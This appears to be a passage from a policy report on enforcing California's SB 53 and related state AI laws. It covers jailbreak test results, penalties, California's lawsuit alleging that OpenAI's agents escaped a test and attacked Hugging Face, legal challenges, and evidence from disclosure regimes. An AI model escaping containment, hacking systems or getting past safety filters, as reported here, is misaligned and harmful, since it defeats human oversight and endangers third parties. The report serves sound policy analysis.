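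The attorney general's November lawsuit is about the later attack on Hugging Face, and the statutes in its caption are California's unfair competition and nuisance laws. The California Attorney General's Office does allege that OpenAI "failed to comply with its own internal policies". The lawsuit is also loosely connected to the February dispute, because the disputed line in the framework was about controlling powerful models inside the company, where the July attack began. But different models carried out the attack, and nobody has shown that the safeguards in question would have stopped it.

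### Checking a promise of "robust" safeguards

Suppose Northgate promises in its framework that it "maintains robust safeguards against jailbreaks". An outsider publishes a jailbreak a month after Northgate releases a new model, and the California attorney general investigates whether the company broke its promise.

The first two steps are easy. Northgate has only one framework, it has not changed since the release, and the sentence plainly applies to the model. The check stalls when the attorney general has to decide what evidence would show that the safeguards were not robust. The published jailbreak isn't enough, since no safeguard stops every attack. Nor would a clean test result prove that the safeguards were robust, because the testers might have been unskilled or had too little time.

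In its framework, OpenAI similarly promises that models with High capability will have "robust and effective safeguards" before release. Its system card for GPT-5.3-Codex gives unusually detailed results. Suppose Northgate's records contained the same figures.

In one campaign, testers spent 1,375 hours attacking OpenAI's cybersecurity filter. They found six complete universal jailbreaks, about one for every 229 hours of work, and 14 partial ones, which worked on at least four of six test requests. OpenAI concluded that getting past the filter took a high level of effort and did not treat the findings as a reason to delay the release.

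The UK AI Security Institute needed about 10 hours to develop a universal jailbreak for a version of the model with the filter on. With up to 200 attempts per request, the jailbreak succeeded on about 78% of a set of forbidden cyber requests that OpenAI supplied. When OpenAI tested the filter on deliberately difficult examples, it caught 77.8% of the dangerous user requests and 88.8% of the dangerous answers.

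Both figures are accurate, but Northgate's lawyers would emphasise the 229-hour average and the state would emphasise the 10 hours. OpenAI noted that more skilled teams found universal jailbreaks faster, while less skilled teams spent longer and found none, so the average depends heavily on which testers a company hires. The testers in the 1,375-hour campaign also attacked the filter on earlier models. The filter was only one of several safeguards, and OpenAI could still detect and ban a user who got past it.

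More evidence would not necessarily settle whether Northgate's safeguards were robust. The attorney general could subpoena every test report, a whistleblower could describe the managers' doubts, and an auditor could confirm the figures. The attorney general would then know how the safeguards had performed but still have no standard for deciding whether that performance was robust. Expert witnesses could testify about what other companies achieve, but if every company's model has a universal jailbreak, Northgate could argue that its own model was no worse than normal.

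Northgate's internal documents are the best evidence of what it meant by "robust." If its test plan stated that a robust safeguard must withstand forty hours of expert attack, the attorney general could hold the company to that definition. An email in which a manager called the safeguards "nowhere near robust" would also help. But a company that never defined the word might have no such documents.

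The state could still win an extreme case, such as if Northgate had released the model with its filters switched off. ARI warned in 2025 that without a strong requirement for third-party verification, SB 53 might be enforced only in fairly egregious cases. The Northgate example suggests that verification alone would not solve the problem. An outside team could have established in ten hours how weak the filter was, but the attorney general would still have had to argue about whether the adjective applied to it.

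### Proposals for stronger verification

The July 2025 version of California's SB 53 would have required developers to undergo an audit every year, according to the California Assembly Privacy and Consumer Protection Committee (2025). Lawmakers removed the requirement before the bill passed. The expert report on which they based the bill had stated that "transparency alone is insufficient" and that independent verification was necessary.

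*Trust but Verify* (Ziosi and colleagues, 2026) is the most detailed recent study of how to implement SB 53. The Carnegie Endowment published it on 10 November, with Scott Singer as lead writer. It calls the law a critical first step that should produce evidence for later policy. It recommends that California strengthen its "evaluation and assessment ecosystem", ensure that the government receives enough information about serious incidents, and prepare for AI that fully automates AI research.

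The study also describes the approach behind SB 53 as one that "empowers government bodies to verify industry claims". That is generous to the present law, which gives Cal OES no power to inspect a developer and leaves the attorney general to use subpoenas. But the study identifies an early decision, how detailed frameworks should be, that matters a great deal for promises like Northgate's. If officials persuaded companies to define their terms, evaluators would have something to measure.

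Finding enough independent evaluators may be difficult. Since working on the study, one of its writers has joined Cal OES, another has joined Anthropic, and a member of its advisory group has joined OpenAI. This suggests that regulators and the companies they oversee are recruiting from the same small group of experts, though it doesn't discredit the study.

Support for outside checks has grown nonetheless. In August 2026, California's legislature passed State Senator Jerry McNerney's bill to set up a voluntary system in which independent organisations verify companies' safety claims, according to Telecompaper's *Californian law-makers back voluntary AI safety framework with third-party checks*. In October, *‘Evaluators’ are supposed to keep AI from killing us all. No pressure* (Johnson, 2026) reported that California and dozens of countries wanted mandatory audits, but that lawmakers were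 still learning about the pitfalls. In December, *California bill would place third-party safety auditors in major AI companies* (Washenko, 2026) described a proposed Assure Act that would also extend the state's rules to more companies and to the development of models.

Auditors inside OpenAI could have resolved much of the factual dispute over GPT-5.3-Codex before the release, because they could have seen how staff were using the model. They might also have noticed the unclear table and asked OpenAI to fix it. They would have been less help in interpreting the word "robust" without a standard to apply.

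Gallagher suggests financial auditing as a model. In the United States, the Financial Accounting Standards Board, an expert nonprofit overseen by a federal regulator, writes the accounting rules, and auditors check companies' books against them. She and the policy analyst Dean Ball think policymakers probably should not write the technical standards themselves. A specialist body could revise its tests more often than a legislature can amend a statute, but no such body yet exists for AI.

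## Penalties, lawsuits and legal challenges

If an investigation shows that a large developer has broken its framework, the state's attorney general can sue the company. The maximum fines under the framework laws are small for companies of this size. California's November 2026 lawsuit against OpenAI relies on older laws rather than the framework laws.

### What the states can punish

SB 53's penalty clause, reproduced in Counsel Stack's *California Statutes* (2026), applies to a large frontier developer that makes a forbidden false statement or fails to publish or send a required document, report a critical safety incident, or comply with its own framework. The penalty depends on the violation's severity. New York's clause, in Public.Law's *N.Y. General Business Law Section 1427*, lists the same failures but allows a higher penalty for repeat violations. Illinois has the same maximum penalties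 as New York, according to Latham & Watkins.

| | California | New York | Illinois |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum for a first violation | $1 million | $1 million | $1 million |
| Maximum for each later violation | $1 million | $3 million | $3 million |
| Who can sue for these penalties | Attorney general | Attorney general | Attorney general |
| Can private parties sue to enforce the act? | No express ban, but they cannot recover the penalties | No | No |

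New York also charges $1,000 a day for failing to file a required disclosure statement, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments S8828 2026*.

Someone injured in an attack planned with help from a jailbroken model can't sue under the New York or Illinois act. California's statute is less explicit, as Wilson Sonsini points out, but the only clear private right to sue it creates is for covered employees who face retaliation. They can seek court orders and attorney's fees.

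SB 53's good-faith exception covers only false or misleading statements. If Northgate's staff made a reasonable mistake and sent outside testers the wrong version of its model, the exception might cover the company's public claim that it ran the promised test, but not its failure to run it. A court could still treat an honest mistake as less severe and impose a smaller penalty.

Lawmakers in California and New York had considered much larger sums. The California State Assembly cut SB 53's maximum from $10 million to $1 million. New York's original act allowed $10 million for a first violation and $30 million for later ones. The vetoed SB 1047 allowed penalties of up to 10% of a model's computing cost for a first violation and 30% for later ones, according to the Future of Privacy Forum. If Northgate had spent $300 million on computing for a model, it could have owed $30 million for a first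 violation and $90 million for a second.

Anthropic's revenue in the third quarter of 2026 was $17 billion, according to its securities filing, or about $128,000 a minute. At that rate, the company took in $1 million roughly every eight minutes, and $3 million, New York's maximum penalty for a later violation, in about 23 minutes. A company that only just qualifies as large, with $500 million in annual revenue, takes in $1 million in about 17 and a half hours. A fixed maximum becomes less of a deterrent as companies grow, whereas a penalty tied to revenue or computing costs would have grown with them.

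### How many violations one failure makes

The total also depends on how a court counts violations, which SB 53 does not specify. Suppose Northgate skips its promised forty-hour test for three models and writes in each transparency report that it ran the test. The attorney general could plausibly count three breaches of the framework and three false statements, for a maximum of $6 million. Northgate would argue that each false statement only described a breach the state had already counted. The state has the better argument, because the statute lists the two failures separately and a company can commit either without the other.

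A more aggressive reading would count each day that an untested model stayed on the market as a separate violation, so one skipped test could cost up to $100 million over 100 days. This reading is harder to defend because the statute mentions violations but not days, and it already adjusts each penalty for severity. New York's daily charge for missing disclosure statements also shows that legislators specify daily penalties when they intend them, although a California court would give little weight to another state's drafting.

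New York's law does not make clear when a violation counts as "subsequent" and so carries the higher maximum penalty. If the attorney general proves four breaches in a single lawsuit, the last three might count as subsequent, which would allow $10 million in total. Or a violation might be subsequent only if it follows an earlier court finding, which would limit the total to $4 million.

The state would need to impose 170 maximum penalties under SB 53 to reach 1% of Anthropic's revenue for that quarter. The fines are therefore unlikely to deter a company that expects a large profit from releasing a model early. A fine could matter more as a formal finding that the company broke the law, which customers, investors and other regulators might use.

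### Investors, contracts and charity law

Securities law could expose a company to much larger losses than the fines. A publicly traded company must not mislead investors about matters important to them. If Northgate told investors that it tests every model for forty hours, and its shares fell when a newspaper revealed that it had stopped, shareholders could sue to recover their losses. For a company worth $200 billion, a 1% fall is $2 billion, or 2,000 times the maximum fine for one violation of SB 53.

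Investors would find a securities lawsuit over a false statement about a test hard to win. They would usually have to show that the test mattered to investors, that the revelation caused their losses, and that the company knew its statement was false or was reckless about it. Courts also tend to dismiss claims based on general assurances such as "we take safety seriously". Securities law therefore gives companies another reason to avoid precise promises, although it also makes misstating whether they have kept them riskier.

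A lawsuit can also affect a share sale before the case is decided. When Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026, The Next Web's *Florida becomes the first state to sue OpenAI, naming Altman personally* noted that the suit added legal risk just as the company was expected to file for an initial public offering.

Contracts can be stricter than the statutes. A bank that licenses Northgate's model could require Northgate to follow its own framework, report failed tests within a week, and let the bank cancel if it does not. The bank would then have a remedy that does not depend on the attorney general. But a business customer will mostly bargain over its own risks and has little reason to pay for protection against a stranger who misuses the model elsewhere.

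California also has its own binding agreement with OpenAI, which Attorney General Rob Bonta signed when he cleared the company's restructuring in 2025. It required security commitments, including an internal committee to review each model's safety and security. This account comes from Shopifreaks' *California attorney general Rob Bonta investigates OpenAI over the Hugging Face hack* (2026), which relays reporting by Politico. Bonta and Delaware's attorney general, Kathleen Jennings, have also told OpenAI's board that safe deployment is "mandated by OpenAI's charitable mission" and that they will enforce it, according to MLex. This authority comes from OpenAI's origins as a charity, so it would be of little use against Google or xAI.

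### California's suit against OpenAI

Bonta sued the OpenAI Foundation and OpenAI Group PBC in San Francisco Superior Court on 16 November 2026, over the July attack in which OpenAI's agents escaped a test and broke into Hugging Face. He had announced an investigation in September and served a subpoena on the 30th.

The complaint's caption cites California's Unfair Competition Law, which prohibits unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices, and a section of the Civil Code on public nuisance. Public nuisance covers interference with rights shared by a community or a large number of people, according to Xinhua's *California sues OpenAI over alleged cybersecurity failures* (2026).

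SB 53 does not appear in the caption or introduction. The remedies also suggest that the state is not suing directly under SB 53, because it seeks $2,500 per violation from each defendant instead of that act's much higher maximum penalty. The state could still try to prove a breach of SB 53 without seeking that act's penalty, because an unfair competition claim can treat the breach of another statute as an "unlawful" practice.

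In its deception claim, the California Attorney General's Office alleges that OpenAI misled customers and the public by saying that it monitored its models robustly and tested them in environments secure enough to stop them from breaking out. The state also alleges that OpenAI knew the models were dangerous, removed protections for the tests, and missed or ignored signs in the preceding weeks that agents had already escaped.

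The state also alleges that OpenAI was not open about how often this happened. OpenAI acknowledged more than 80 losses of control to investigators but had publicly disclosed only 27, according to Xinhua. A court would need to know how OpenAI had described the 27. Calling them a complete list would have been false, but if OpenAI had presented them as examples, the state would have to show that leaving out the others misled people.

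The allegation most like an SB 53 claim is that OpenAI broke its own rules. According to Headwaters Wire's *California sues OpenAI, alleging its AI agents escaped testing and attacked websites* (2026), an AI-assisted summary of the complaint, the state alleges that the company lacked the continuous, robust monitoring its Preparedness Framework called for. Because the state is suing under general law, it can rely on that older policy without having to prove that SB 53 made it binding.

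OpenAI spokesperson Drew Pusateri said the lawsuit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI laboratory has identified. *California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Boone, 2026) reports that he also pointed to detailed technical and independent reports OpenAI had published since the attack, stronger safeguards, and a framework for recognising when agents depart from the company's instructions or goals. He said OpenAI had worked constructively with Bonta's office and would continue to do so.

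That answer is more useful against the nuisance claim than the deception claim. If every laboratory has trouble controlling its agents, OpenAI can argue that it was no more careless than its competitors. Its new safeguards may also reduce the need for a court order. But a company can have the same problem as its competitors and still describe its precautions inaccurately. In the reported remarks, Pusateri did not address whether OpenAI's earlier assurances were true. The state's allegations are unproven.

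Like the attack, the lawsuit concerns containment during tests rather than jailbreaks. The state writes that OpenAI tries to reduce the risks by putting safeguards in its public models, but objects that the company leaves them out during experiments.

The lawsuit does show what older law can add to SB 53. Bonta summarised the rule as "don't build or test things that can hurt people without proper safeguards" (Barmann, 2026, *California AG Sues OpenAI For 'Public Nuisance,' Lack of Oversight*). SB 53 does not impose that rule, because it lets each company decide which safeguards are proper. Under nuisance law or the ban on unfair practices, a judge could decide that a company's precautions were inadequate even if they matched its framework. Such a review would resemble the duty of care in SB 1047, but the court would apply it after the harm.

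### What the suit could cost OpenAI

The state could recover far more or far less than SB 53's maximum, depending on what the court counts as a violation. The table applies the $2,500 penalty to both defendants. The number of misled customers is hypothetical, and the others come from accounts of the attack and the investigation.

| What the court might count | Number | Maximum total |
|---|---|---|
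| Acknowledged losses of control | 80 | $400,000 |
| Agents that attacked Hugging Face | About 700 | $3.5 million |
| Hacking actions | About 17,600 | $88 million |
| Misled customers | 1 million | $5 billion |

Courts do not have to adopt any of these measures, and a judge would be unlikely to impose billions of dollars in penalties for a few general statements. But California courts have sometimes counted one violation for each person who received a misleading message. A company that publishes one false assurance to a large audience could therefore face a larger penalty under the older law, even though that law's maximum per violation is 400 times smaller.

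The state also wants OpenAI to return money it allegedly obtained improperly and surrender profits from the alleged violations, and it wants court orders to stop the practices. For a company of this size, the orders might matter most. A judge could require OpenAI to isolate its test systems or monitor its agents continuously, and could punish it for disobeying, whereas SB 53's penalty clause provides only for monetary penalties.

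### Using deception law to enforce a promise

Ordinary deception law becomes relevant when a company tells people what its safeguards are, but it does not require the company to adopt any. The US Federal Trade Commission has long used this law against companies that broke promises in their privacy policies.

Suppose Northgate writes in its framework that it "attacks every model for forty hours before release" and repeats the sentence on its sales page. It then cuts the test to two hours and leaves both statements online. The attorney general would first have to show how an ordinary reader would understand the sentence, then use Northgate's records to prove it untrue, and finally argue that customers were likely to be misled. The state would not have to prove that anyone had jailbroken the model, because the violation is that Northgate's testing did not match its description.

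SB 53 strengthens this approach by requiring disclosure. Before the act, Northgate could have avoided a deception claim by publishing nothing about its safeguards. It must now publish a framework, and the state can compare the statements in it with Northgate's conduct.

Deception law also covers promises a company makes outside its SB 53 framework, so the state can still sue over those in voluntary policies, launch posts and advertisements. The Unfair Competition Law generally does not require proof that the company meant to deceive, and it lacks SB 53's specific exception for reasonable statements made in good faith.

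But a company can break a promise without having deceived anyone. If Northgate wrote "we intend to test our next model for forty hours" and later ran out of time, its statement might have been honest when it was written. Under SB 53, failing to follow its framework would itself be a violation. Vague language is a problem in deception cases too, since a judge might dismiss "robust safeguards" as praise that any company gives its product.

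Other states can sue AI developers under deception law without passing a framework law. PPC Land (2026) reports that Florida's June lawsuit against OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, seeks up to $10,000 per violation. Four of its ten counts allege deceptive or unfair practices, and the others include negligence, product liability and public nuisance. By November, at least eight states were suing the company over ChatGPT, according to Boone. Those cases mainly concern harm to children and users in crisis, most of which falls outside SB 53's definition of catastrophic risk.

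In August, Iowa Attorney General Brenna Bird led 15 states in demanding that OpenAI immediately stop the tests that had led to the Hugging Face attack. In September, the nonprofit Legal Advocates for Safe Science and Technology (LASST) sued OpenAI over the attack under a California computer fraud law, according to Focal News' *California Sues OpenAI Over Rogue AI Agent Hacks* (2026). Private parties can also bring unfair competition claims in California, but they generally have to show that they lost money or property because of the practice. A paying customer whom Northgate misled might qualify, but a member of the public who was only put at risk would not.

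### Federal preemption

Congress could cancel the framework duties, because a valid federal law overrides conflicting state laws. Opponents of state regulation have sought such a law several times. In July 2025, the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove a proposed moratorium on state AI laws from a budget bill. That autumn, supporters tried to add a similar provision to the annual defence bill. A bipartisan coalition of 36 state attorneys general objected, according to the California Attorney General's *Attorney General Bonta, Bipartisan Coalition Urge Congress to Stand Up* (2025). Congress passed the bill without the provision.

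In December 2025, President Trump ordered the Justice Department to set up a task force to challenge state AI laws in court. An executive order cannot repeal a state statute, so the task force would have to persuade judges that a law was unconstitutional or conflicted with existing federal law. That is harder while Congress has not passed a comparable law on frontier safety.

In March 2026, the White House again urged Congress to override state laws. A comprehensive AI bill was still pending in Congress in mid-November, despite support from OpenAI and Anthropic, according to Barmann. No federal statute had displaced the state laws by then.

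A future statute that overrode only state rules written for frontier AI would remove the duties to publish and follow a framework, but probably leave general deception and nuisance law in place. Bonta could then continue a case like the one against OpenAI, while Northgate could delete its framework and say nothing more about its safeguards. A broader statute might also stop states from applying their general laws to the development of AI models.

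SB 53 contains a narrow clause of this kind, which overrides city and county rules adopted since the start of 2025 that relate specifically to how frontier developers manage catastrophic risk. A city could not use such a rule to set its own jailbreak test, but its general business laws would remain in force.

Companies can also raise constitutional objections without a new federal statute. In a Hawaii case over OpenAI's safety commitments, the plaintiff, Tamlyn Hunt, argued that Congress had preserved the states' authority when it passed the 2025 budget law, and that this undermined one of OpenAI's constitutional defences (MLex, *Attorney alleging OpenAI abandoned safety efforts says US states can regulate AI*, 2025). Congress's decision not to ban state AI laws as a group makes it harder to claim that it wanted states to stay out of AI, but does not show that each law is constitutional.

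### The free-speech objection

The most developed court challenge to an AI disclosure law concerns AB 2013, a California act that requires developers of generative AI to publish high-level summaries of their training data. xAI sued California Attorney General Rob Bonta in federal court on 29 December 2025, calling the act a "trade-secrets-destroying disclosure regime", according to Bloomberg Government's *xAI Sues California Attorney General Over Training Data Law* (2025). AB 2013 has no enforcement clause, so the state would probably enforce it through the Unfair Competition Law, according to a commentary from the Institute for Law & AI.

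xAI argues that the act violates the First Amendment by forcing it to speak. It also alleges discrimination by viewpoint, because the act treats training data for security or military models as more deserving of secrecy than data for creative writing, as Law360's *XAI Seeks To Block Calif. GenAI Training Data Disclosure Law* explains. Its other claims are that the act destroys its property in trade secrets and is too vague.

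The trial court refused to suspend AB 2013 while the case continued, and xAI appealed. Transformer's *The lawsuit that could kill all AI transparency laws* reports that both the outcome and its effect on SB 53 and the other framework laws will depend largely on how strictly the Ninth Circuit Court of Appeals reviews compelled disclosure.

| Level of review | What the state must roughly show | Who favours it | Likely effect on framework laws |
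|---|---|---|---|
| Strict scrutiny | The law is narrowly designed to serve a compelling interest | xAI | Many disclosure duties would be at risk |
| Intermediate scrutiny | The law substantially advances an important interest | The trial court applied it | Duties could survive, but companies would have stronger grounds to sue |
| Rational basis | The law reasonably serves a legitimate interest | California and LASST | Most duties would probably survive |

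Ben Rashkovich, senior counsel at LASST, expects the courts to favour California. Chris MacKenzie of Americans for Responsible Innovation also thinks an xAI victory is unlikely but warns that it could have very large consequences. Both groups oppose the lawsuit, so their predictions are not neutral. xAI has a useful precedent from 2024, when the same appeals court blocked parts of a California law that made social media companies report how they defined and moderated categories such as hate speech. Elon Musk's company X brought that case.

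SB 53 might be harder to defend than AB 2013 in one respect. Courts are more willing to let a state make companies disclose plain facts about a product, and the training-data summary required by AB 2013 consists mostly of facts. The safety framework required by SB 53 also contains judgements about which catastrophes are plausible and how much protection is enough. A company could argue that the state is making it take a position on a disputed subject.

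In other respects SB 53 is easier to defend than AB 2013. California defends AB 2013 mainly as a way to help consumers choose products, but SB 53 is meant to prevent mass casualties, which is a far stronger public interest. SB 53 also lets companies redact trade secrets, which answers much of xAI's property claim. A company that broke its own framework would have trouble arguing that the framework was too vague, since the company wrote it.

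The duty to publish the framework is the part of SB 53 most vulnerable to a First Amendment challenge. If a court struck down only that duty, Northgate might still have to write a framework and follow it, but outsiders could no longer check whether it did. The ban on misleading statements is relatively safe, because the First Amendment gives little protection to deceptive commercial speech. A performance standard, such as a rule requiring a model to withstand a forty-hour attack, should also be easier to defend than a duty to publish an opinion about risk, because it would mainly regulate the product.

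## Evidence on whether disclosure and self-set rules change company behaviour

Even if courts uphold the duty to publish a safety framework, publication may not make any model harder to misuse. SB 53 is the only one of the three laws in force, and no published study appears to measure its effect on how well safeguards resist jailbreaks. The available evidence comes from fields where governments have long required companies to publish information or write safety plans, and from scorecards that grade AI developers mainly on their documents.

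### Restaurant grades

In November 1997, a Los Angeles television station broadcast hidden-camera footage of unsanitary restaurant kitchens. Two months later, a county ordinance began requiring restaurants to display a grade card from their latest hygiene inspection. County inspectors had scored restaurants for years, so the main change was that customers could now see the result.

Jin and Leslie, in *The Effect of Information on Product Quality*, compared restaurants' inspection scores and revenue before and after Los Angeles County introduced hygiene grade cards. Cities within the county adopted the ordinance requiring the cards at different times, which helped the researchers separate its effect from other trends. The average score rose 20%, from about 75 to 90, but they attributed only about a 5% increase to the cards. They also found that customers responded to the grades. A restaurant's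 revenue did not depend on its hygiene score before the cards, but afterwards restaurants with an A earned 5% more than those with a B.

Their best-known finding was that the cards reduced hospital admissions for foodborne illness by 20%. In *New Evidence on Information Disclosure through Restaurant Hygiene Grading*, Ho, Ashwood and Handan-Nader (2019) reproduced that result but concluded that the grades had not caused the drop. A large salmonella outbreak had struck Southern California before the ordinance, and illness then fell across the region. When Ho and colleagues applied the original method to nearby counties that had not changed their grading, they found nearly the same apparent effect.

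In a reply with the same title, Jin and Leslie (2019) maintained that illness had fallen in Los Angeles relative to central and northern California. They accepted that the difference from the rest of Southern California was insignificant, but suggested that the county's rules might have influenced its neighbours. That is possible, but hard to distinguish from the end of a shared outbreak. Ho and colleagues did not re-examine the findings on scores and revenue, so the evidence that the cards changed restaurants' behaviour is stronger than the evidence that they improved public health.

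Scores can also rise because inspectors become more generous. The Transparency Policy Project reports grade inflation in San Diego and inconsistent scoring by inspectors in New York.

The effect of disclosure also depends on how officials present the information. *Digitizing Disclosure*, a study with the review site Yelp and the city of San Francisco, found that posting hygiene scores on Yelp reduced customers' intention to buy from low-scoring restaurants by 12%, relative to those with higher scores. The study also found that a prominent alert about poor conditions reduced intention to buy by a further 9% and made a restaurant less likely to receive a second alert.

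In some cities in Los Angeles County, restaurants could choose whether to display their hygiene grade card. Jin and Leslie found that hygiene there improved almost as much as where display was compulsory. Economists' explanation is that when anyone can easily verify quality, good firms advertise it and customers suspect the firms that stay silent. The restaurants might also have expected display to become compulsory soon. Still, the result suggests that an official, standard measurement may matter more than the legal duty to publish it.

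### Toxic releases and hospital report cards

Since the late 1980s, many US industrial plants have had to report how many pounds of listed chemicals they release each year. The Environmental Protection Agency publishes the figures in the Toxics Release Inventory. Reported releases of the chemicals on the original list fell by almost half over roughly the first decade of reporting.

Investors seem to have been an important audience. James Hamilton found in 1995 that companies in the Inventory lost an average of $4.1 million in market value on the day the agency first released the data. Two years later, Shameek Konar and Mark Cohen found that the companies whose shares had fallen most later cut their emissions more than others in their industries.

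Not all of the decline can be attributed to the Inventory, because Congress also tightened air pollution law in 1990. Some of the reported decline might not have happened, because plants report their own releases, often from estimates. In 2006 de Marchi and Hamilton compared these reports with readings from government air monitors. The monitors did not always show a drop where plants had reported large reductions, and the reported figures for lead and nitric acid looked especially unreliable.

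Hospital report cards show how an accurate measure can also do harm. In the early 1990s, New York and Pennsylvania published death rates for heart surgery. David Dranove and co-authors (2003) used national data on elderly patients to compare those states with others. The report cards helped match patients with suitable hospitals, but they also gave surgeons a reason to avoid very sick patients, whose deaths would have worsened the surgeons' figures. On balance, care cost more and sicker patients did worse, at least in the short run. Ho and colleagues summarise the study as finding that the cards reduced social welfare.

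Phillip Leslie, who co-wrote the restaurant study, warned of a similar problem with grades for health insurers. He said in a Stanford GSB article (2005) that insurers might change their behaviour to get the best grade, even if the criteria were not ideal for them.

### Written plans

The closest precedents for safety frameworks are laws that make companies write plans to reduce their own risks. *Are management-based regulations effective?* (Bennear, 2007) evaluated laws of this kind that 14 states had adopted to control toxic chemicals. Each plant had to review its production processes and set its own goals and procedures for reducing risk. Massachusetts, for example, required plants to write a plan but not to carry it out, so SB 53 is stricter on that point.

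Bennear compared plants in states with these planning laws to plants elsewhere, before and after the laws. Plants that had to plan reduced their reported toxic releases more, and were more likely to change their processes to produce less pollution in the first place. A likely reason is that planning uncovered savings that managers had overlooked. However, the states that passed such laws might have differed from the others in ways the study could not fully control for.

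*The Impact of Quasi-Regulatory Mechanisms on Polluting Behavior*, a later study of these programmes, also used differences in when states adopted them and how they designed them. It found "strong evidence that these mechanisms can affect pollution outcomes", including a significant effect from a 1990 federal law on pollution prevention. It also noted that better monitoring could raise or lower reported releases, depending on whether regulators could verify the reports. A plant that expects a check may report pollution it would otherwise have left out.

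Food safety provides some further support. Travis Minor and Matt Parrett (2017) found that illnesses linked to juice fell after the federal government required processors to identify hazards and write plans to control them. But the rule also set a performance standard, requiring processors to reduce the most important germs by a factor of 100,000, so the study can't show that plans alone would have worked.

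Plans have changed company behaviour less where nobody outside the industry enforced them. Under a programme called Responsible Care, the US chemical industry's trade association required its members to assess accident risks, train employees and write emergency plans (Coglianese and Nash, *Management-Based Strategies*, 2006). The programme did not set a level of safety that plants had to reach. Andrew King and Michael Lenox (2000) found that members improved their environmental performance more slowly than non-members. They attributed this to the lack of explicit sanctions, which let companies benefit from the programme's reputation without doing the work.

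| Policy | Shared measure | Who could act on it | Who checked | Main result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Los Angeles restaurant grades | Inspection score | Diners | County inspectors | Higher scores; effect on illness disputed |
| Toxics Release Inventory | Pounds of each chemical | Investors, neighbours, regulators | Limited government checks | Large reported reductions, some of them doubtful |
| Heart surgery report cards | Death rate | Patients and their doctors | State health authorities | Better matching, but worse outcomes for sicker patients |
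| State pollution planning laws | Pounds of each chemical | Plant managers and regulators | State agencies, to varying degrees | Larger reported reductions |
| Responsible Care | Pounds of each chemical | The trade association | No outside body at the time of the study | No faster improvement by members |

These cases suggest that disclosure changes behaviour when people can compare the figures, when somebody can reward or punish a company for them, and when a regulator can catch false ones. For self-written plans, the regulator's ability to catch false figures seems to matter most. Bennear could detect an effect only because plants in every state were already reporting pounds of pollution in the same way. SB 53 requires plans but has no equivalent of the Inventory for jailbreaks, so an improvement would be hard to detect.

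### What scorecards show about AI developers

The most systematic test of AI companies' voluntary promises covers the years before SB 53. In *Do AI Companies Make Good on Voluntary Commitments to the White House?*, Wang, Huang and colleagues (2025) scored 16 companies on eight commitments that the White House had secured from 2023 onwards. They split the commitments into 30 yes-or-no questions and looked for answers in what each company had published by the end of 2024.

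The average score was 53%. OpenAI scored highest at 83% and Apple lowest at 13%. Companies did worst on protecting model weights, with an average of 17%, and 11 of the 16 scored zero.

A company could score zero because it had done nothing or because it had done the work and published nothing about it. Wang and colleagues acknowledge this and note that a company may have good security reasons not to disclose how it protects its model weights. On the misuse questions, a company earns credit for attacking its own models, hiring outsiders to do so and reporting on the tests, whether or not the attacks succeed.

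*The Foundation Model Transparency Index* (2025), from Stanford's Center for Research on Foundation Models, provides better evidence that public rankings can change what companies publish. The researchers ask 100 questions about each developer. The average score rose from 37 in 2023 to 58 in 2024, when they used the same questions but invited companies to submit the information themselves. Some companies disclosed more when the researchers asked them directly and published the answers side by side, although the two editions did not cover exactly the same companies.

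The average then fell to 41 in December 2025. Much of the fall may be because the researchers made several questions harder and added new companies. But the share of contacted companies that agreed to submit a report also fell, from 74% the year before to 30%. IBM scored 95, while xAI and the image-generation company Midjourney scored 14. Stanford CRFM published these results just before SB 53 took effect, so they are more useful as a baseline than as evidence about the law.

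The latest scorecard, the Future of Life Institute's *AI Safety Index* (2026), uses evidence collected up to 3 June. Seven outside experts graded nine companies on 37 indicators and found that Anthropic, OpenAI, Google DeepMind, Meta and xAI had published fuller frameworks as American and European legal deadlines approached. This is the best sign so far that regulation has affected what developers write.

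The index also describes these frameworks as having "weak teeth". Few contain numerical thresholds, a weakness that earlier editions also criticised, so repeated public criticism doesn't seem to have persuaded companies to commit to them. The Future of Life Institute cautions that it can't verify companies' claims and has to assume their official reports are truthful. Its grades also depend on the judgement of a small panel that applies no fixed weights.

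### Documents and resistance to attack

The institute graded companies' frameworks about two months before FAR.AI published its jailbreak tests, so those results can't have influenced the grades. The table compares the grades with the test results for the four companies that appear in both.

| Company and model tested | Grade for safety framework | Estimated cost of a universal jailbreak |
|---|---|---|
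| Anthropic, Claude Fable 5 | B− | None found below $14,000 |
| OpenAI, GPT-5.6 Sol | C+ | None found below $14,000 |
| Google, Gemini 3.1 Pro | C | Under $300 |
| xAI, Grok 4.5 | D | $58 |

The companies with better frameworks also had stronger safeguards. But four companies are too few to establish that one caused the other, and a company that spends heavily on safety will probably have both. The differences in framework grades also don't match the differences in safeguard strength well. OpenAI's and Google's grades are only one step apart, but the estimated cost of breaking their models differs by a factor of at least 46.

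All four companies had published frameworks, and SB 53 had been in force for almost seven months, when FAR.AI reported these results. Publication had not brought their safeguards to a similar level. The weaker companies had access to the information they needed to improve. According to *Introducing the AI Security Leaderboard*, every weakness FAR.AI found belonged to a known class of attack, and the defences were publicly described and already in use at other developers. Some of the successful jailbreaks used components that a person could find online in about 15 minutes.

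### Before and after SB 53

If safeguards appear to have improved since SB 53 took effect in January 2026, the law is not necessarily the cause. Vidovic and Khanna (2011) asked a similar question about voluntary pollution programmes, namely whether companies had cut emissions more than they would have anyway. By December 2025, the UK AI Security Institute had already reported a steep rise in the effort needed to break some models' safeguards. Companies might have been preparing for the law, but it did not specify how resistant safeguards had to be.

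According to METR, companies began publishing frameworks in September 2023, so SB 53 did not create the practice. The law did lead some of them to write new documents to comply, but its effect on the content is less clear, because xAI kept its numerical limit in one such document and dropped it from the next.

Researchers have started to track changes that developers make to their safety frameworks without disclosing them, as in *Silent Revision* (2026). This research can show whether companies obey the rules on publishing revisions, but it only measures changes to documents, and a company might quietly delete a promise and still strengthen its filters.

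A convincing study of safeguards would run the same attacks on successive models from companies that the law covers and companies that it doesn't. This would be hard to do well because the law covers only a few companies, the others differ from them in size, nationality and ability, and European rules took effect around the same time. Anthropic also added a filter to Fable 5 after the US government's export controls. Crediting that improvement to SB 53 would repeat the kind of mistake Ho and colleagues found in the restaurant study.

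FAR.AI's leaderboard could eventually help, because it applies one method to every model and expresses the result as a dollar cost. But it launched in July 2026, too late to provide a measurement from before the law.

### Whether the figures are comparable

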